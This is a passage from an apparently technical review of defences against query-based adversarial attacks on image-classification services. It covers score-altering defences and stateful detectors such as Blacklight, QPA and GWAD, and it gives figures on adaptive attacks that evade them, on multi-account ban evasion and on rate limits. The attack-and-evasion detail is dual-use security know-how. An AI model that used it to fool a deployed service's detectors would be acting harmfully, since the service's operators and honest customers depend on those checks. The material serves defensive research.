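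Outside groups have tested AAA, and two of them independently broke its sine version. The figures for DLD and GCD come from their designers. The retest of RLS in the GCD paper isn't independent either, because AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh is the last author of both the GCD and RLS papers.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

All four of these defences alter the scores but keep the label. They don't move the decision boundary, so they remove no adversarial examples. An attacker who finds the scores misleading can switch to a label-only attack, so altering scores can never hinder a competent attacker more than hiding them would. Fu et al., Dashtbani et al. and Chen et al. all say that label-only attacks are outside the scope of their defences. The latter two add that such attacks take thousands of queries, while score-based ones take dozens. That is an obstacle if queries are expensive or a service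 limits them, but much less of one for a patient attacker with a few valuable targets.

Altering scores cannot stop a transfer attack that succeeds before the target returns any scores, as MCG's first proposal often did. Chen and colleagues left out attacks that use ready-made substitutes because they thought attackers could not get the training data. That assumption looks doubtful for common kinds of image, because PRISM used about ten publicly available networks.

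One attack tested against AAA, QueryNet, builds its own substitutes by training three networks to copy the target. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended with linear AAA to 50.01% after 100 queries, while Square Attack had left it at 81.36%. Another 2,400 QueryNet queries lowered the accuracy by less than half a percentage point. QueryNet's success therefore seems to come more from its substitutes than from following the target's altered scores step by step.

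Adversarial training does change the boundary, so it can also protect against label-only and transfer attacks. A developer can combine it with AAA. Square Attack, using a Euclidean budget of 2.5, reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model to 25.19%. The model had not been trained on this kind of change. Adding linear AAA raised accuracy under attack to 73.72%. Accuracy on unaltered images remained at 87.02%, the lower level that resulted from adversarial training. The test used only the ordinary attack.

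### The cost to honest users

Users who rely on confidence scores to decide when to trust an answer need those scores to be calibrated and to rank images correctly by certainty. A clinic, for example, might send scans with low confidence scores to a doctor.

By the first standard, AAA is an improvement. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of images with similar confidence. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the error was 2.68% without a defence, 2.20% with sine AAA, 3.02% with weak input noise and 4.01% with RLS. The comparison somewhat favours AAA because AAA includes a calibration step of a kind that a developer could apply without the defence.

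Calibration is an average, though, and can hide large errors on single images. Javeri and colleagues added up the absolute changes to all the scores of each ImageNet image. For example, changing 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 gives a total of 0.50. The average total was 0.11 for input noise, 0.28 for AAA, 0.33 for RLS and 0.58 for GCD. GCD exceeds the limit of 0.5 set for its search, presumably because of the adjustments it makes afterwards. It also takes about 15% more computing time.

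DLD can scramble the confidence ranking of images about which the classifier is almost equally certain. If only the top two classes are counted, the classifier is about 99.7% confident in each of two scans with true margins of 5.90 and 5.80. DLD returns margins of 0.03 and 5.86, which lowers the reported confidence in the first scan to 50.7% and leaves the second at 99.7%. A clinic that sends low-confidence scans to a doctor would send the first one unnecessarily, and in other cases it might fail to send one that needed checking.

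Dashtbani and colleagues recommend RLS mainly for services whose users care more about the top label than about exact confidence. But such a service could return only the label, leaving an attacker no scores to average or rescale.

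## Defences that watch the stream of queries

An attacker who works by trial and error has to send a service many slightly different versions of the same picture, which ordinary users rarely do. A service that stores earlier queries can therefore look for near-duplicates and detect an attack before it succeeds. Researchers call this stateful detection. Unlike altering the scores, it also works against label-only attacks.

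Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Blacklight* that attackers can hardly avoid this pattern, because the perturbation budget forces at least some of their queries to be close together. In the ImageNet attacks they examined, the average distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two randomly chosen photographs.

### A similarity detector for each account

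*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an early detector of this kind. (This Chen is not one of the designers of AAA.) A neural network converts each picture into a list of 256 numbers and is trained to produce similar lists for pictures that look alike, even if one is slightly rotated or shifted. The service compares each new query's list with those of earlier queries from the same account. If the average distance to the 50 nearest lists is below a threshold, the service reports an attack and can close the account. The threshold was low enough that only 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would trigger a false alarm.

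In tests with targeted, label-only attacks, LabSix's NES attack averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections per image, while the Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 neighbours and clears its memory after each alarm. Both attacks eventually succeeded on every image, but if the attacker loses an account with each detection, altering one image with the Boundary Attack takes nearly 300 accounts.

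### How Blacklight makes a fingerprint

Blacklight compares each query with everyone's earlier queries, so it needs a much faster method:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Most small changes disappear.
2. Write the rounded values in one long line and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
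3. Convert each segment into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same segment.
4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries. If more than 25 hashes match any one of them, flag the query.

For MNIST and ImageNet, the segments are 50 values long. Rounded segments that differ even slightly get unrelated hashes, and recovering a segment from its hash is impractical. Blacklight also mixes a secret number, the salt, into the calculation, so an attacker cannot predict which segments will have the highest hashes. The fingerprint acts like a random sample of the picture, except that identical pictures always give the same sample. If a tenth of the segments change, about 45 of the 50 hashes should still match.

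Suppose that a picture has only eight values, a segment has three and a fingerprint keeps three hashes, and that the service flags any query with at least two matches. The hashes in this example are invented:

| Query | Pixel values | Steps of 50, rounded down | Fingerprint | Most matches with an earlier query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's original | 112, 118, 64, 203, 207, 31, 88, 155 | 2, 2, 1, 4, 4, 0, 1, 3 | 902, 731, 655 | none |
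| Another customer's picture | 20, 45, 160, 175, 90, 240, 12, 66 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 1, 4, 0, 1 | 967, 812, 731 | 1 |
| Attacker's altered copy | 115, 114, 67, 199, 210, 28, 85, 158 | 2, 2, 1, 3, 4, 0, 1, 3 | 902, 731, 589 | 2 |

The attacker changed every value by 3 or 4, but only the change from 203 to 199 altered a rounded value. That changed three of the six segments but left two of the three hashes in the fingerprint intact, so the service flags the copy. The other customer's picture shares one hash with the original because both happen to contain the segment 4, 0, 1, but one match is not enough for the service to flag it.

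### Blacklight's results

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a traffic-sign dataset against five targeted attacks, each allowed up to 100,000 queries per image. Two were versions of NES, one using scores and the other using only labels. The others were the Boundary Attack, HSJA (a faster label-only attack) and ECO, which uses scores without estimating a gradient.

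Blacklight detected every attack before it finished. It usually raised the first alarm after two to seven queries and flagged at least 95% of an attack's queries. The exception was the Boundary Attack, for which it raised the first alarm after 19 to 48 queries and flagged 62% to 95% of the attack's queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images set off a false alarm, but the test images were mostly unrelated to each other, unlike those from a customer who sends many similar images.

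A fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes, so a million of them need about 1.6 gigabytes. Comparing a query with 100,000 earlier fingerprints takes a few milliseconds.

The researchers also compared Blacklight with Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10. The service rejected every query it flagged, but the attacker could continue the attack.

| Attack | Queries flagged, earlier detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, earlier detector | Attack success, Blacklight |
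|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HSJA | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The earlier detector's rates are low because it is designed to make one detection per 51 queries, which is just under 2%. The test also puts it at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues meant the attacker to lose an account with each detection, and here the attacker lost only one query.

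### Banning accounts and rejecting queries

A ban works only if new accounts are expensive or difficult to open. Otherwise, an attacker with 300 accounts can switch to another after each ban and continue from the last picture, because the new account starts with an empty history. Chen and colleagues suggest tying each account to a credit card or phone number. A ban also severely penalises an honest customer whose pictures happened to look alike.

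When Blacklight detects a near-duplicate of an earlier query, it rejects the new query but leaves the account open. It compares each query with earlier ones from all customers, so using extra accounts doesn't help an attacker as long as Blacklight detects nearly all of the near-duplicates. An honest customer loses only one answer to a false alarm.

The history cannot grow forever, so Li and colleagues suggest clearing it about once a day. They calculated that an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next reset would need an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years, to alter a CIFAR-10 picture, even with the fastest of the five attacks.

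They also considered giving suspected attackers misleading answers, much as AAA does for everyone. They decided against it because it takes more computing and the service might accidentally give the attacker a useful answer.

### Attackers who avoid matches

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers who adjust their queries to avoid matches can raise their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four stateful defences. These include the detector by Chen and colleagues and Blacklight, which previously had a perfect record.

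Detectors can respond by counting more pictures as similar, but they then flag more honest customers too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate of a general class of such detectors and relates them to false alarms. When Li and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold from 25 matches to 15, false alarms rose to 0.74%, or 7,400 in every million ordinary queries. Detection of HSJA with three times the usual perturbation budget rose only from 55% to 70%.

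Later defences look for patterns across a whole series of queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group from Blacklight's designers, describe one called QPA in *Query Provenance Analysis*. It links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. The adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 4.08% against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, another fingerprint detector. These averages cover six attacks on several datasets, while Feng and colleagues' figure of almost 100% is for the best attacks, so the two studies largely agree about Blacklight.

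QPA needs about 20 queries on average to detect an attack, compared with five for Blacklight, because it examines only groups of more than 15 linked queries. Its worst result was on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive version of Square Attack still succeeded on 20% of the images. Some of these attacks finished within ten queries, too soon for QPA to detect them.

### Responses from 2025 and 2026

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compare the changes between queries instead of the pictures themselves. If x_i is the latest query, the latest change is

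d_i = x_i − x_(i−1)

Their detector, GWAD, computes the cosine similarity between each change and the one before it. NES shows why this is informative. It queries a noise pattern u, then its opposite −u, then a new pattern v. The first change is −2u and the second is u + v. Since random patterns of this size are almost at right angles and have nearly the same length, the cosine similarity is

−2 / (2 · √2) ≈ −0.71

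Park and colleagues found a strong peak at exactly this value, whereas the values for ordinary pictures were widely spread. The peak depends on how the attack draws its noise and hardly at all on the photograph, so a detector trained on one dataset can work on another. GWAD sorts the last 256 similarities into a histogram and passes it to a small neural network. In tests on classifiers not used in its training, GWAD detected at least 99.4% of the query sequences from each of six attacks.

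The researchers report that GWAD also resists two adaptive attacks better than earlier defences did. But an attack that succeeds in a few dozen queries may end before the histogram contains much data from it. The measure also depends on the order of queries, so the service has to decide which ones belong to the same sequence. Grouping them by account would be simplest, but attackers with many accounts would then be a problem again.

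*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's confidence scores to detect the attack. The defence first collects pictures that are loosely similar, using a comparison with a secret random element. Once it has at least 15, it uses a standard statistical test for correlation over time to check whether the scores depend on earlier ones. An attack might produce scores of 0.70, 0.68, 0.65 and 0.61 because it builds each query on the results of the last. Similar stills from a fixed camera might give 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.71, with no such pattern. The service can run this test even if it returns only labels to customers.

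The new defence raised far fewer false alarms than Blacklight. Lee and colleagues tested both on 100 sequences of 50 camera stills with each of two classifiers. Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences with the CIFAR-10 classifier and 96 with the ImageNet one, while the new defence flagged none. Both defences caught all the attack sequences. When the researchers tuned Blacklight to improve its overall accuracy, it stopped flagging the stills but caught only 53% of attacks with the CIFAR-10 classifier and 41% with the ImageNet one.

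Real cameras may be harder for the defence than these stills, because the scores could drift steadily without any attack if a car drives slowly towards the camera or the daylight fades. The adaptive test used only 20 pictures from each dataset. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The test used an attack designed for earlier detectors, so it is unclear how well the defence would work against one designed to disguise the pattern in the scores.

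Stateful detection may also suit text classifiers, since TextFooler sends a nearly identical text for each word it deletes. *Proactive Detection of Query Based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* reports a detection rate of over 99.9% against several attacks on text.

### Attacks with few or no queries

A detector that looks for near-duplicates cannot recognise an attack that sends only one picture, because it has nothing to compare the picture with. An attacker can do this by developing an adversarial example entirely on a substitute model and submitting it once. The detector also misses a trained generator such as MCG when its first output succeeds, and Square Attack when its initial stripes are enough to fool the model.

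However, these defences may detect the queries used to build the substitute or generator. AdvGAN's dynamic version queries the target with original images and altered copies, so Blacklight would probably flag many of these pairs. An attacker who uses publicly available models, or runs a copy of the target on their own computer, avoids this risk.

Attacks that combine a substitute with a short search are easier to catch. Suya and colleagues cut Square Attack's average from 2,317 queries to 117 by adding substitute models, with a success rate of 100% in both cases. A series of 117 similar pictures would still stand out. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against imitations of more efficient attacks, which they made by keeping only a small, evenly spaced selection of each attack's queries. Blacklight detected 89% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the method, when 50 queries were left, and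 31% to 100% when ten were left.

Both Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues recommend combining their detectors with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made with several models. When Li and colleagues tested this combination on CIFAR-10, the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues never succeeded. This is encouraging, but the attack dates from 2016, and an attacker with a collection of well-trained public models would be a harder test.

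### Rate limits, prices and privacy

A rate limit slows an attack even if the service doesn't recognise it. If a service allowed 10,000 queries per account per day, the 2.7 million queries of LabSix's median label-only attack would take 270 days with one account but less than three with a hundred. Attackers can therefore get around per-account limits, as they can bans, by using more accounts. A single limit shared by all customers would let an attacker use up everyone's allowance.

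Attackers can't avoid a charge for each query by opening more accounts, unless new accounts come with free queries. But honest customers would also have to pay a price high enough to deter attackers, and they may send far more queries. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand, Square Attack's average of 73 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 would cost about 11 cents. At a hundred times that price, the attack would still cost only about $11, while a customer with a million ordinary photographs would pay $150,000 instead of $1,500. Prices and rate limits are much more useful against attacks that need tens of thousands of queries, so they work best when the service also hides its scores, which forces attackers to send more queries.

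Stateful detection also puts customers' privacy at risk, because the service has to keep some record of what they send. This matters most for pictures such as medical scans. Partly to protect privacy, Chen and colleagues store the 256-number lists instead of the pictures, and keep them only for a limited time. Blacklight's hashes reveal less, and the service can change the salt whenever it clears the history. But fingerprints are designed to recognise pictures the service has received before, so anyone who obtained both the fingerprints and the salt could check whether a particular photograph had been submitted.

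Storing the query history for longer makes it harder for attackers to wait for a reset, but it also means keeping customers' data for longer. *Counter-Samples* (2025) proposes a stateless alternative, which does not rely on a record of past queries.
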